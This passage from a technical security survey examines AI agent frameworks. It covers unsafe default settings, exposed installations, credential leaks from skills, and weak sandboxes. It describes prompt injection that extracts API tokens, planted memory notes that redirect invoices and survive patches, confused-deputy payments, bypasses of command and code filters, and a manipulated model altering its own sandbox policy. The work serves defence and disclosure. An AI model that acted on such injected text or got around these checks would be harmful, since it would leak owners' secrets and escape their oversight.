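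## Unsafe default settings

MCP leaves authorization optional, so whether a server has a login depends on what its developer built and which settings the person who installed it left unchanged. A default is the behavior a user gets without choosing. It is unsafe if keeping it exposes the user to a serious attack they had no reason to expect.

### Defaults, coding errors and misconfigurations

If no available setting would have prevented the problem, the cause is a coding error. For example, AutoGen Studio's MCP endpoint stayed open whichever login method the operator turned on. If a safe setting did exist, it matters who chose the unsafe one and whether the user could see the consequence.

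| | User could see the consequence | Consequence was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chose the value | Open trade-off | Unsafe default |
| User chose the value | Misconfiguration | Misleading setting |

Matching Discord users by display name was an unsafe default in OpenClaw, because owners had little reason to suspect that a stranger could adopt a friend's name. It now requires a setting that begins with "dangerously", so an owner who lets a stranger in this way has misconfigured the program. OpenClaw's Twilio option is closer to a misleading setting, because "less secure" understated the risk of skipping the signature check on requests from outside.

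OpenClaw documents that commands on the host run without approval prompts, but an owner who installed the program by following a friend's instructions may never open that page. A warning shown when people choose a setting reaches more of them than one in the documentation.

The same default can also be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Anyone who tries Langflow on a laptop can see that it doesn't ask for a password, and this poses little risk there. On a public server, the same automatic login gave any visitor what they needed to exploit the public-flow flaw, CVE-2026-33017. The person who moved the program to the server may not have thought of the missing password as a setting.

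### The defaults that matter in agent frameworks

Network binding is the address on which the control plane listens. Together with authentication, it determines who can give the agent commands. Without a login, a control plane that listens only on loopback is exposed to other local programs and some web pages, while one that listens on the wider network is exposed to everyone who can reach the machine.

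Other defaults affect how much damage an attacker can do after gaining access or manipulating the model. They determine whether a person must approve commands, whether commands run in a sandbox, which tools the model can call and which outside addresses the agent's code can contact. Blocking unfamiliar addresses makes it harder for an attacker to obtain private files the agent can read, unless the agent can also send email.

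The table compares the defaults of four frameworks. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a library for building agents that includes a web server. Codex CLI is OpenAI's command-line coding agent. Its row is based on Daniel Vaughan's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), a blog post that summarizes OpenAI's documentation.

| Framework | Who can connect | Limits on what the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Programs on the same machine, with a token or password | Host commands run without approval prompts, and outside a sandbox unless the owner sets one up |
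| ADK | Anyone who can reach its server, which does not authenticate callers | The sandbox for code execution is off in deployments to Google's cloud |
| Codex CLI | The local interface, or authenticated remote sessions | The sandbox is on, the agent can write only to the project folder, and network access is off |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | Depends on the developer's application | The SDK refuses tools that the developer has not listed, unless an approval function permits the call |

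Codex CLI has the strictest defaults, partly because a coding agent, unlike an assistant that answers messages and looks things up online, can do much of its work in one folder without a network connection. However, Daniel Vaughan points out that MCP servers run outside Codex's sandbox, so these defaults don't protect a user who connects a vulnerable server from its flaws.

OpenClaw's defaults restrict who can call the agent but place few limits on what it can do, which fits its policy of one trusted operator per gateway. They offer less protection once an attacker's text reaches the model. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a test by Shan and colleagues in which OpenClaw's default protections succeeded 17% of the time on average across 47 attack scenarios. Prompt injection and attempts to escape the sandbox were the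 hardest to stop. The 17% depends on which attacks the researchers picked, so it doesn't predict how often a real attack would fail.

### Google's development assistant

On August 5, 2026, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented flaws in several agent frameworks, including ADK, at the Black Hat conference. *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) reports that ADK included an assistant for developers that anyone could call over the web interface without authentication. The assistant did not appear in ADK's list of applications. ADK's command for deploying an agent to Cloud Run, Google's service for running programs in the cloud, also published the assistant.

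Daniel Vaughan explains that the assistant could write files, and that the server could then run their contents when it loaded them. A stranger could therefore run code on the server and get the API keys stored there and the permissions of its Google Cloud service account.

Callahan reports secondhand that Google at first refused to classify this as a bug, then issued a partial fix and paid the researchers $3,133.70. Tal sounded less critical in Claroty's podcast interview, *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, and said that all the vendors had recognized the work with bounties. Tal mentioned some friction, but the example was Cloudflare's decision not to publish advisories.

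Google's documentation suggests why the company might have refused. In ADK's command-line reference, Google describes the server's endpoints as unauthenticated and tells developers to run the server only on a trusted network, and to put their own authentication and authorization in front of it before exposing it to the public or to several users. If the whole server is open by design, one more open endpoint could seem consistent with that.

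This reasoning works for endpoints that run a developer's own agent, because the developer knows the agent exists and what it can do, and can tell from the warning what a stranger could reach. It works badly for an assistant that the developer did not write and could not see in the list of applications. Google chose to include that assistant, and the consequence was hidden from developers, so it was an unsafe default even though Google had documented the missing login.

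During deployment, Cloud Run may prompt the developer to choose whether to admit callers without authentication, and the default answer is no. But the deployment command in Google's tutorial *How to deploy a gradio frontend app* includes an option that lets unauthenticated callers reach the assistant. The command also adds ADK's development interface, which is optional and left out by default in ADK's deployment guide.

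A developer who copies the tutorial's command therefore gets a more open service than either product provides by default. The settings in an official example work much like defaults because people copy the command to avoid choosing options, even though they are technically setting them themselves.

Two other ADK flaws have CVEs. NVD's *CVE-2026-4810 Detail* describes missing authentication combined with code injection, which let an outsider run code on an ADK server, including one on Cloud Run. Google fixed it in version 1.28.1 and in the second test release of version 2. The flaw sounds similar to the one in the assistant, but Callahan writes that Google issued no CVE for the assistant, so the two may be separate flaws.

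The other flaw is in ADK's development web server. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79696* (2026), published in September, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. If the common testing package pytest was installed, an outsider could run code by replaying a specially prepared test session. According to the record's title, the cause was an incomplete denylist, a list of forbidden code that had left something out. Google itself assigned this CVE, so it does not treat the documented lack of a login as an excuse for every attack by an outsider. The dispute over the assistant is therefore better understood as a disagreement about which attacks that excuse covers.

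### Ruflo's changed default

Ruflo, formerly called Claude Flow, is an open-source platform that runs groups of agents for Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) describes CVE-2026-59726, a flaw that researchers at Noma Security found. The flaw, which has a CVSS score of 10, let an outsider with no account run code in a Ruflo installation, take its keys for model providers, read users' conversations and change the agents' memory.

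Noma disclosed the flaw on June 30, 2026, and within 24 hours Ruflo released a fix that made a locked-down configuration the default. By the test above, Ruflo is mostly responsible for the earlier open default, because its developers chose it and could replace it quickly once they were told of the consequence.

The new default did not undo what an intruder might already have done. A patch replaces the program's code but leaves the agent's memory in place, and the program later adds data from that memory to its prompts. If an intruder had added a note that the owner likes copies of all invoices sent to a certain address, the patched program would still load that note.

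SC Media describes this as a new class of risk. Intruders have long left behind things that survive a patch, such as extra user accounts, but cleaning up an agent's memory is a new problem. An administrator can check a program file for tampering by comparing it with the original. No such original exists for an agent's memory, and a planted note can look just like a real one.

SC Media advises Ruflo users to replace their AI provider keys, which an intruder may have copied, and to rebuild their containers from a clean image, which removes altered software. It also advises them to check the agents' memory for signs of tampering. Replacing keys and rebuilding containers are routine, but someone has to read the memory and judge each entry. An owner who knows when the exposure began could instead restore an earlier backup, but would lose whatever the agents had learned since.

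### How many OpenClaw installations are exposed

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw installations run from hundreds to 500,000. A count of this kind can measure three different things:

- A reachable installation answers requests from the internet. A scanner can establish this by connecting to it and recognizing the reply.
- An unauthenticated installation also does something for a caller who presents no credential. To establish this, the scanner has to request a function that ought to be protected.
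- An exploitable installation is one that an attacker could actually use to do harm, which depends on its version, its settings and what it has access to. Scanners usually infer this from the version number, because testing it would mean attacking someone else's machine.

The lowest figure comes from the security journalist Brian Krebs. According to Zheng and colleagues, Krebs reported in March 2026 that hundreds of OpenClaw administrative interfaces were open to the public internet and exposed complete configuration files, including API keys and other secrets. The interfaces therefore required no authentication. Zheng and colleagues cite this among the evidence of "confirmed breaches", which is an overstatement, because an open interface shows only that someone could have taken the secrets.

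Secondary papers repeat totals as high as 500,000. Without a date, a method and a description of what the scanner counted, readers cannot compare such a figure with the hundreds Krebs reported or use it to estimate reliably how many owners an attacker could harm. Even a careful scan for reachable servers can mislead, because one installation can have several addresses and some servers are decoys run by security companies.

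The three counts can differ widely. In the survey of MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, fewer than half of the reachable servers lacked authentication, and most of those examined held little that needed protection. OpenClaw's proportions could be quite different, since people install it to work with their own files and accounts.

A scan for exposed servers can also miss exploitable installations. Before version 2026.1.29, OpenClaw's control page had a flaw (CVE-2026-25253) that let a web link supply a gateway address. The page connected to that address without asking and sent it the user's authentication token. Zheng and colleagues explain that an attacker only had to get the user to click the link. The connection started in the user's own browser, so even an installation that no scanner could reach was at risk.

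The scans also give little evidence of who is at fault for the exposure. OpenClaw's documented default is to listen on loopback, so if a current installation is reachable from the internet, someone has probably changed that setting or put a forwarding service in front of the gateway. Under the test above, this could be a misconfiguration, or it could be a misleading setting if the owner wanted to reach the assistant from a phone and wasn't warned that everyone else could reach it too.

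### The dispute over responsibility

When researchers report that a framework runs dangerous code, its maintainers sometimes answer that the feature works as intended and that whoever deploys it must do so safely. Shen and colleagues collected several of these replies. One concerned CVE-2024-23751, which involves a LlamaIndex feature that lets a model write database commands. A LlamaIndex maintainer wrote, "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL," and thought developers who build on LlamaIndex were responsible for understanding the risk. A Langflow maintainer, responding to a report about code execution, thought that even a sandbox would not stop malicious users, because there are too many ways to escape one, and that administrators therefore had to keep clients from running code.

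There is a good argument behind these replies:

1. Running code or database commands is what these features are for, so a fix that prevented it would remove the feature.
2. Whether a particular command is harmful depends on the application. MetaGPT, for example, writes software and has to test it, and a program that deletes files may be exactly what the user asked for.
3. Only the deployer knows the application, its data and its users.
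4. Therefore, the deployer has to decide what to permit.

Filtering out dangerous code does not solve the problem. LangChain's maintainers tried this for a feature that runs Python written by a model, but researchers kept finding ways around the filter. A filter that seems to work may be worse than none if a deployer trusts it and gives the feature access to something valuable.

Shen and colleagues doubt that deployers can carry this responsibility. They argue that many users lack the security knowledge to configure open-ended tools, and put convenience first. Zheng and colleagues add that people without technical training may not know a risk exists, because security reports are full of jargon. Even if they do, the documentation may not tell them how to address it, or they may lack the computer skills to follow the instructions. A safe default avoids these obstacles because it doesn't require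 users to do anything.

Neither paper measures how often people misconfigure agent frameworks. Shen and colleagues studied vulnerabilities and how developers responded to them, rather than users. Zheng and colleagues rely largely on research into other software, including Whitten and Tygar's 1999 study of security interfaces and an analysis of 435,207 public posts that found non-experts often struggled with security and privacy. Agent frameworks are probably no easier to configure than the software in those studies.

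Developers tried to fix 159 of the 221 vulnerabilities in Shen and colleagues' data, and the researchers count 116 of these attempts (73%) as effective. That total includes 12 vulnerabilities that attackers can still exploit if the user configures the program badly. The researchers themselves have doubts about these 12, and excluding them lowers the rate to 65%. Of the 43 attempts that failed, 17 consisted only of a security notice, a move to a package labeled experimental, or both.

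An experimental package is a better remedy than this count suggests. LangChain moved its code-running feature into a package that developers must install separately. Shen and colleagues are right to count the flaw as unfixed, because the code is as exploitable as before. But the feature is no longer installed by default, and developers who want it must choose a package whose name indicates the risk.

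The maintainers' argument is strongest when the deployer is a programmer. LlamaIndex is a library, and it is reasonable to expect someone who connects it to a database to use an account with limited access. The argument is much weaker for an installed program like OpenClaw. In *ASTELD*, a comparison of agent platforms, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) argue that the choices that opened OpenClaw to non-technical users also caused its most serious vulnerabilities. Their examples are the chat interface, the program's deep access to the machine and a marketplace where people could publish skills without permission. If they are right, OpenClaw attracted the users least able to compensate for its defaults.

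Zheng and colleagues offer a skill called Aegis4All, which audits an OpenClaw installation and guides the owner through repairs. It could help worried owners who don't know what to do, but it won't reach those who have never heard of the risk, because they would have to find and install it first.

The argument that only the deployer knows the application also applies to only some defaults. A library's developer cannot know which database tables a customer-service bot should read. But Google did not need to know a developer's application to see that strangers should not be able to call a hidden assistant that writes files. The accessibility that Li and colleagues describe does not require an open control plane either, because a program can generate its own password when it first starts. Approval prompts and sandboxes inconvenience users more, since they interrupt or prevent some work, so developers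 can more reasonably disagree about those defaults.

Holding deployers responsible also assumes that the framework's own checks work. The Langflow maintainer advised keeping clients from running code, but an administrator who turned on the login and admitted only trusted colleagues could still be exposed to CVE-2025-3248, because the code checker did not authenticate callers. An administrator who kept Langflow's default automatic login was not following the advice at all.

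Shen and colleagues suggest tools that recommend settings for a particular use and warn people about dangerous ones at deployment. A framework could also refuse to start if it is set to accept connections from other machines with its login turned off. This would inconvenience some legitimate users, such as a company that already has a login service in front of the framework, but they could override the refusal with a setting whose name states the risk. Everyone else would learn of the problem before strangers could connect.

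## How frameworks store, pass and leak credentials

A login keeps strangers out of an agent framework only while its token or password stays secret. The framework also stores credentials for the services its agent uses. Many of these are API keys, and most API keys work for anyone who has them, so a thief who copies one can usually use the service without further access to the agent.

### The life of an API key

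Suppose the owner of an OpenClaw installation wants it to compare invoices with the records in an online accounting service. The owner creates an API key on the service's website, saves it on the computer and installs a skill that uses it. Something can go wrong at every stage of the key's lifecycle. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts its classification of leaks from two catalog entries, CWE-798 and CWE-200. The table adds the closest entries for the other stages.

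| Stage | What can go wrong | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | The key permits more than the job requires | CWE-266, incorrect privilege assignment |
| Stored | A developer writes the key into source code, or a file holds it unencrypted | CWE-798, hard-coded credentials; CWE-312, cleartext storage |
| Loaded by the runtime | Code that has no need for the key can read it | CWE-653, improper isolation or compartmentalization |
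| Used by a tool | The tool sends the key to the wrong party, or puts it in a command line that other programs can see | CWE-201, sensitive information in sent data; CWE-214, visible sensitive information when starting a process |
| Written to logs or model context | People or programs that should not have the key can read it there | CWE-532, sensitive information in a log file; CWE-200, exposure to an unauthorized actor |
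| Revoked | The service still accepts a key that should have stopped working | CWE-613, insufficient session expiration |

The owner may be unable to avoid the weakness at the first stage. If the accounting service offers only full-access keys, a skill that needs to read invoices can also delete them.

Storing keys involves a similar compromise. An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts, and using one keeps the key out of the source code. But programs normally pass copies of their environment variables to every program they start. Encrypting a file that contains the key protects it if someone steals the laptop or a backup. However, an agent that works unattended has to decrypt the key without anyone typing a password, and other code running under the owner's account can usually do the same.

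### Ambient authority

A component has ambient authority if it can use a permission just because of where it runs. Operating systems mostly assign file permissions to user accounts, and memory and environment variables to processes. They don't distinguish between a framework and a skill that runs inside its process, so every component in the process can use every secret the process holds. A skill that runs as a separate program often has the same access, because it inherits the environment variables and can open the owner's files.

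Chen and colleagues found a skill that offered to fetch weather forecasts but also read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker. The framework did not verify that a weather skill needed those credentials, so the skill did not have to bypass any check.

Under the principle of least privilege, the accounting skill would receive the accounting key, and the weather skill would receive no keys. Chen and colleagues recommend a version in which the model and the skills run with separate memory and network access. A malicious weather skill could still request the accounting key, but the owner would see the request.

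Ambient authority is a bigger problem for agents than for most programs because an agent tends to collect credentials. SANS, an organization that trains security professionals, points out that a single agent can combine access that would otherwise be spread across many accounts. SANS also notes that MCP uses OAuth to authorize access but doesn't specify how to store the resulting credentials.

### Credential leaks in agent skills

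Chen and colleagues studied skills from SkillsMP, a large open marketplace. They took a snapshot of all 170,226 skills in February 2026 and drew a random sample of 17,022. They then narrowed the sample in three steps:

1. Static filtering: Software searched the skills' descriptions and code for terms and formats associated with credentials. It then checked whether the descriptions told the agent to do something with a credential, and whether the code passed one to a network request, a log or a file. This left 3,156 skills.
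2. Testing: The researchers ran each skill with Claude Code in an isolated container, using fake credentials with unique markers. They ran it three times on normal tasks and three times on tasks in which outside content, such as a web page, told the agent to reveal a key. A skill stayed in the study if it showed signs of a leak in at least two normal runs or one attack. This left 1,427 skills.
3. Review: Three researchers compared what each skill did with what it was supposed to do. They judged 907 skills benign, usually because sending the credential was a declared and necessary part of the job.

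The remaining 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. The researchers classified 437 as vulnerable through negligence and 83 as malicious. If the sample is representative, the marketplace contained about 5,200 skills that leaked credentials. This is probably an underestimate, because the detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could miss a key that the code first copied to another variable. Other marketplaces may have different rates.

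The classification has ten patterns, six for malicious skills and four for negligent ones. The most common malicious pattern was a back door that gave an attacker control of the machine, which appeared in 55 of the 83 malicious skills. The table shows the four patterns of negligence. A skill can appear in more than one row.

| Pattern | Where the credential appears | Issues | Vulnerable skills |
|---|---|---|---|
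| Information exposure | Printed output, debugging messages, replies from services | 1,007 (73.5%) | 352 (80.5%) |
| Hardcoded credentials | Source code, documentation, configuration files | 249 (18.2%) | 107 (24.5%) |
| Insecure storage | Command-line arguments, web addresses | 110 (8.0%) | 77 (17.6%) |
| Artifact leakage | Command history, temporary files, caches | 5 (0.4%) | 5 (1.1%) |

About one skill in 160 contained a hardcoded credential. That figure covers files that developers published, including configuration files, but not the private configuration files on owners' machines, which often hold secrets on purpose. For example, according to Zheng and colleagues, the files exposed in the OpenClaw installations that Krebs reported also held bot tokens and OAuth secrets.

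Chen and colleagues also found references to AI coding assistants in the development history of 72% of cases with hardcoded credentials. They conclude that these tools spread insecure habits, but they do not report how often skills without hardcoded credentials have such references. If most skill developers use AI assistants, we would expect a high percentage even if the assistants had no effect.

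Deleting a hardcoded key from a skill does not revoke it. After the researchers reported the leaks, developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, independent copies of a project that the original developer cannot edit. Having the service cancel the key makes every copy of the key useless, so developers should do this before they clean up the code.

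### How printed output reaches the model

Information exposure affects so many skills because agent frameworks capture a program's printed output and put it in the model's context so that the model can see the result. Developers often print a value, such as a token, to check that their code works. When they run the program themselves, the value appears only on their own screen. If they forget to remove the print statement, the model receives a copy of the credential when an agent runs the program.

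One skill for Google's office software printed an access token and a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens. Chen and colleagues confirmed in a test that prompt injection could extract them. The conversation containing the tokens may also go to an outside model provider and into the framework's saved history, so they can spread even if nobody attacks the agent.

Logs can spread credentials further. AWS's *CVE-2026-15737* (2026) describes a flaw in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) library for building agents. The library recorded every user prompt and the agent's complete response in monitoring data, without masking anything. If a response contained a token, anyone with permission to read the logs could find it, even without access to the agent.

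Not every credential in a model's context reaches an attacker. If only the owner talks to the agent and it reads nothing from strangers, the model provider may be the only outsider to receive it. Chen and colleagues write that 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) leak credentials during normal execution, but in their tests only 283 leaked in at least two of the three normal runs. The larger number must include skills that leaked rarely or only when the researchers supplied hostile text. An agent that browses the web may well encounter such text, but the distinction matters to an owner who can keep it out.

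### A token sent to the wrong gateway

A program can also give a credential directly to an attacker. OpenClaw's CVE-2026-25253 was in the control page, which owners open in a browser to manage the gateway. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), from a security company that found and reported the flaw, traces it to three operations:

- The page took a gateway address from the link that opened it and saved the address.
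- It connected to that address as soon as it loaded.
- It included the owner's stored token in the opening message.

An owner might reasonably want a link to a particular gateway, and the page had to present a token to gain access. Together, these two operations let anyone who could get the owner to open a link choose where the token went.

The page sent the token as soon as it connected, without first verifying that the server was the owner's gateway. Encryption would not have prevented this, since an attacker can run a properly encrypted server under their own domain name. Restricting the gateway to loopback did not prevent it either, because the owner's browser made the connection. To use the stolen token against a gateway on loopback, an attacker had to exploit another flaw, in how the gateway handled connections from other websites.

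GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) classifies the flaw as CWE-668, exposure of a resource to the wrong sphere, and gives it a CVSS score of 8.8, which is high because the token carried an administrator's rights. depthfirst notes that an attacker with the token could read the owner's messages and, depending on the installation, keys for other services such as Stripe. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), CISA recorded that a demonstration of the attack existed and rated the technical impact as total.

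Since version 2026.1.29, the page has required the owner to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. This helps an owner who notices that the address is unfamiliar. A stricter design would store each token with the address it belongs to and never send it anywhere else, much as MCP now requires clients to store credentials separately for each authorization server. The update did not cancel tokens that attackers had already copied, so depthfirst advised owners who suspected a leak to replace their tokens.

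### A package name and an agent's AWS credentials

The Code Interpreter in Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, lets an agent run code in a sandbox. Customers can attach an execution role, an identity with its own permissions, so that the code can use other AWS services. BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, explains in *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* that each sandbox is a small virtual machine containing a service that supplies the role's credentials. This is another case of ambient authority, because code can get the credentials just by running in the sandbox.

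On September 28, 2026, BeyondTrust reported that an attacker could sometimes obtain these credentials using only a specially written software package name. AgentCore's Python library has a helper that installs packages in the sandbox, and it inserted each package name into a shell command, so an attacker could add commands through the name.

In *A Package Name Was All It Took*, Smith (2026) describes AWS's two attempts to fix this. The helper originally rejected names containing any of five characters, but the list omitted another character that also lets a second command begin. A name could also contain options for the installer, including one that made it fetch packages from an attacker's server (AWS, *CVE-2026-12530*, 2026). In April, version 1.6.1 replaced the list of forbidden characters with a pattern that names had to match.

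Sergio Garcia, a researcher at BeyondTrust, found that the new pattern allowed almost any text in the part of the name that lists optional extras. In July, version 1.18.1 tightened the pattern. It also addressed the underlying mistake, which was letting the shell interpret a name as instructions, by quoting each name so that the shell treats it as text.

*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists three conditions for the credentials to leak: the attacker had to influence a package name, the application had to use a vulnerable version of the library, and the customer had to have attached a role to the Code Interpreter. The isolation around the sandbox held throughout, but it didn't protect the credentials because they were available inside the sandbox.

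AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), its notice about the second flaw, says that an attacker might run commands in the sandbox but does not mention credentials. It tells customers who cannot upgrade not to give the helper any untrusted or model-generated names. If an application must accept names that are not fixed in advance, AWS advises checking them against strict naming rules first. GitLab's *CVE-2026-16796* files the flaw under CWE-88 (argument injection), so a count of credential leaks based on CWE labels would miss it.

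The flaw probably made little difference where an attacker could already influence the code the agent wrote, because that code could request the credentials without the flaw. The flaw mattered more in applications that ran only trusted code but took package names from users or from a project's list of required software. Customers whose code doesn't need other AWS services can avoid the leak by not attaching a role, as BeyondTrust recommends.

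### Redacting output

Chen and colleagues recommend that frameworks search printed output for credentials and remove them before the text reaches the model or the logs. This would address the most common pattern in their study without requiring every skill developer to find their own debugging lines.

Redaction works best for keys with a recognizable format, such as OpenAI and AWS keys, which begin with fixed characters, unlike ordinary passwords. A framework can also search for the exact values in its credential store, but this misses tokens that a skill obtains while it runs, like those in the Google example. Both methods can miss a key that a program has encoded or split into pieces.

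Redaction also does not stop a skill from sending a key straight to an attacker, because the key never appears in the printed output. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 68 skills sent credentials to attackers over the network.

### Short-lived and narrow tokens

A service can limit the damage from a leak by issuing tokens that expire soon and permit only a few actions. If the accounting service gave the agent a token that could only read invoices and expired after an hour, a thief who found it in last week's log could not use it.

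An automated attack, however, can use a token within seconds. The AWS credentials in BeyondTrust's research were temporary, but an attacker who kept running code in the sandbox could have requested new ones. A short lifetime also gives little protection if the refresh token leaks, as it did in the Google skill.

A service can make tokens harder to use if stolen by binding each one to a private key held by the client. The client must then prove with each request that it has the key. Okta, which sells identity software, supports a standard for this called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). A token copied from a log would not work on another machine, but malicious code inside the client may be able to use the key or have the client make the request.

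Narrow permissions help even when an attacker acts immediately. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports on an attack on AgentCore that the security company Zenity published in October. Someone who could chat with one public agent could get its AWS credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including their source code, private conversations, memory and stored API keys. If the agent's role had been limited to that agent, the same message would have exposed far less.

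According to Zenity, AWS made it harder to obtain the credentials in February and narrowed the default role between June and the end of September. AWS does not consider the issue a vulnerability. But many customers may never have chosen the role's permissions. AgentCore's starter toolkit creates a role automatically, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In early December, AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. Separate identities could make narrow permissions easier to set up, but someone still has to decide what each agent needs.

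### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the key and uses it on the agent's behalf. In the accounting example, the agent requests a particular invoice from the broker. The broker checks whether the agent is allowed to have it, adds the key to the request and sends the request to the accounting service. It then returns the invoice without the key. The model, the skills and the agent's logs never receive the key, so neither a debugging line nor prompt injection can expose it.

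This works only if the broker is separated from the agent. If both run under the same user account, a skill may be able to read the broker's files. The broker also has to authenticate its callers, since any program that can give it instructions can use the key. It should attach each key only to requests for the service that issued it. If the agent could choose the destination, an attacker could have the broker send the key to their own server, as OpenClaw's control page did with its token. The broker is also an attractive target because it may hold the keys for many agents.

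Even a well-built broker doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. If the key permits payments and text in an invoice leads the agent to pay a stranger, the agent sends the broker a correctly formed request and the broker adds the key. The attack works without the attacker ever learning the key. SANS says any MCP connection to a tool can create the same problem if the agent's credentials permit too much.

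The broker is nevertheless a good place to limit what the agent can do, because every request that uses the key passes through it. The broker could refuse payments to accounts the owner has not approved, or let the agent only read invoices. A misled agent could then no longer pay the stranger through the broker, but it could still read the invoices and, if it has an email tool, send their contents to the stranger.

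## Sandboxes and isolation between components

Developers usually use a sandbox to isolate an agent from a credential broker and the rest of the machine, but they apply the word to mechanisms of very different strength. We can compare these mechanisms by what enforces their limits and whether the confined code can change those limits.

### Five ways to limit an agent's code

A command filter in the framework reads each shell command before it runs and allows or refuses it. A language-level restriction works inside the program that executes the code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in IronClaw, a security-focused alternative to OpenClaw. IronClaw runs its tools in a WebAssembly runtime that limits them to the agent's workspace folder and web addresses on an allowlist, but tools on MCP servers run outside this runtime.

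The other three methods depend on a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network. If an agent has its own user account, the kernel stops it from opening the owner's private files. A container gives code its own view of files, processes and the network, but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program on the host called the virtual machine monitor controls its access to the real hardware.

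| Method | What enforces the limit | How confined code might change or escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Command filter | The framework, before the command runs | A command that means something different to the shell, or a change to the list of approved commands |
| Language-level restriction | The runtime that executes the code | A language feature the designers overlooked, or a tool outside the runtime |
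| Separate user account | The host's kernel | Folders the account can still write to, or a kernel flaw |
| Container | The host's kernel, following the container's settings | Unsafe settings, shared folders or a kernel flaw |
| Virtual machine | The virtual machine monitor and the processor | Shared folders or a flaw in the monitor |

*Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them. In a virtual machine, hostile code runs on a stripped-down kernel and would then have to escape the virtual machine monitor to reach the host. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that Amazon Web Services and the commercial agent sandboxes E2B and Vercel Sandbox run customers' code in small virtual machines of this kind, called microVMs. gVisor, a program that falls between containers and virtual machines, handles a container's system calls (requests to the kernel)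 itself, so the container has less direct contact with the host's kernel.

The table is only a rough ranking. *SideKernel* does not rank virtual machines against Seatbelt, a macOS feature in which the host's kernel enforces a policy on each program, because which is stronger depends on the attacker. Settings can also matter more than the isolation method. For example, a virtual machine that shares the owner's whole home folder protects the owner's documents less than a container that shares nothing.

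### Why a command filter is not a sandbox

A filter checks the text of a command before the shell interprets it. The shell then joins lines, fills in variables and runs nested commands, so it may start a program that the filter did not identify. The filter has no control over a command once it is running.

OpenClaw fixed three flaws of this kind between February 22 and 24, 2026. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that a program can tell what a command is by reading it:

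- The shell joined text across a line break in a way the filter did not expect, which hid a nested command.
- The owner could approve a program that bundles many small tools, including a shell, and the saved approval then covered everything in the bundle.
- The filter looked for the full names of forbidden options, but some programs also accept shortened names.

Each fix gave the filter one more rule about how commands work. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running approved commands without a shell instead. The framework would name one program and pass it each argument as a separate value. No shell would interpret the command, although an approved program can still do harm with a badly chosen argument.

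Command filters failed similarly in most of the open-source agents in one survey, which SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) summarizes.

LangChain's PALChain module answered arithmetic and logic questions by running Python code written by a model. The first version did not check this code at all, and the resulting vulnerability was catalogued in 2023 as CVE-2023-36258. According to Shen and colleagues, the developers then added a filter that parsed the code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of a program, and rejected certain imports and function calls. This was more careful than searching the text, because the filter could recognize the parts of the program.

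Researchers got around the list of forbidden functions by using one that was not on it (CVE-2023-44467). The developers added that function, and researchers then used Python's introspection features, which let code find forbidden functions through ordinary objects. The developers blocked those features too, but other bypasses remained. One maintainer eventually conceded that approaches that filter out parts of a program were "impossible to guarantee".

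The maintainer contrasted this with an allowlist, which lists the parts a program may contain. Shen and colleagues object that an allowlist would defeat the purpose of an open-ended agent. Their objection is persuasive for a general assistant but weaker for PALChain, because arithmetic needs very little of Python.

Filtering is nevertheless the most common repair. In Shen and colleagues' data, developers used it for 93 vulnerabilities and an isolated environment for two. At least 24 of the 93 filters failed because their rules were incomplete. A filter can still catch commands that a model issues by mistake, because they aren't disguised to get past it.

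### OpenClaw's container settings

OpenClaw's optional sandbox uses Docker containers unless the owner chooses another method. Docker's settings determine which host folders a container can access, which network it joins and which kernel protections apply. Before version 2026.2.15, OpenClaw passed these settings to Docker without checking them. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the isolation came entirely from Docker's defaults, so any setting that overrode a default could remove the isolation.

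Three container settings were especially dangerous. The first was a bind mount, which makes a host folder visible inside the container and could expose system files or the socket that programs use to control Docker. Code that can use this socket can escape its container by having Docker start another one with access to the whole host. The second setting placed the container on the host's network, and the third turned off kernel protections that limit what a container can do.

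OSV's *CVE-2026-27002* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.7. According to GCVE's *GHSA-W235-X559-36MG* (2026), the flaw could be exploited only if an attacker influenced the sandbox settings or the operator pasted in settings from an untrusted source. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest that a malicious plug-in or an agent with access to the configuration could have influenced the settings. This was realistic because until April a manipulated model could change several protected settings, including the sandbox policy.

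The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six. Its most important addition was a validation module that checks the settings before OpenClaw creates a container. The module refuses to mount listed system folders, Docker's socket, or any folder that contains them. It simplifies paths and follows symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, before comparing them. OpenClaw also began to reject host networking and settings that turn off kernel protections, and to report dangerous settings in its security audit.

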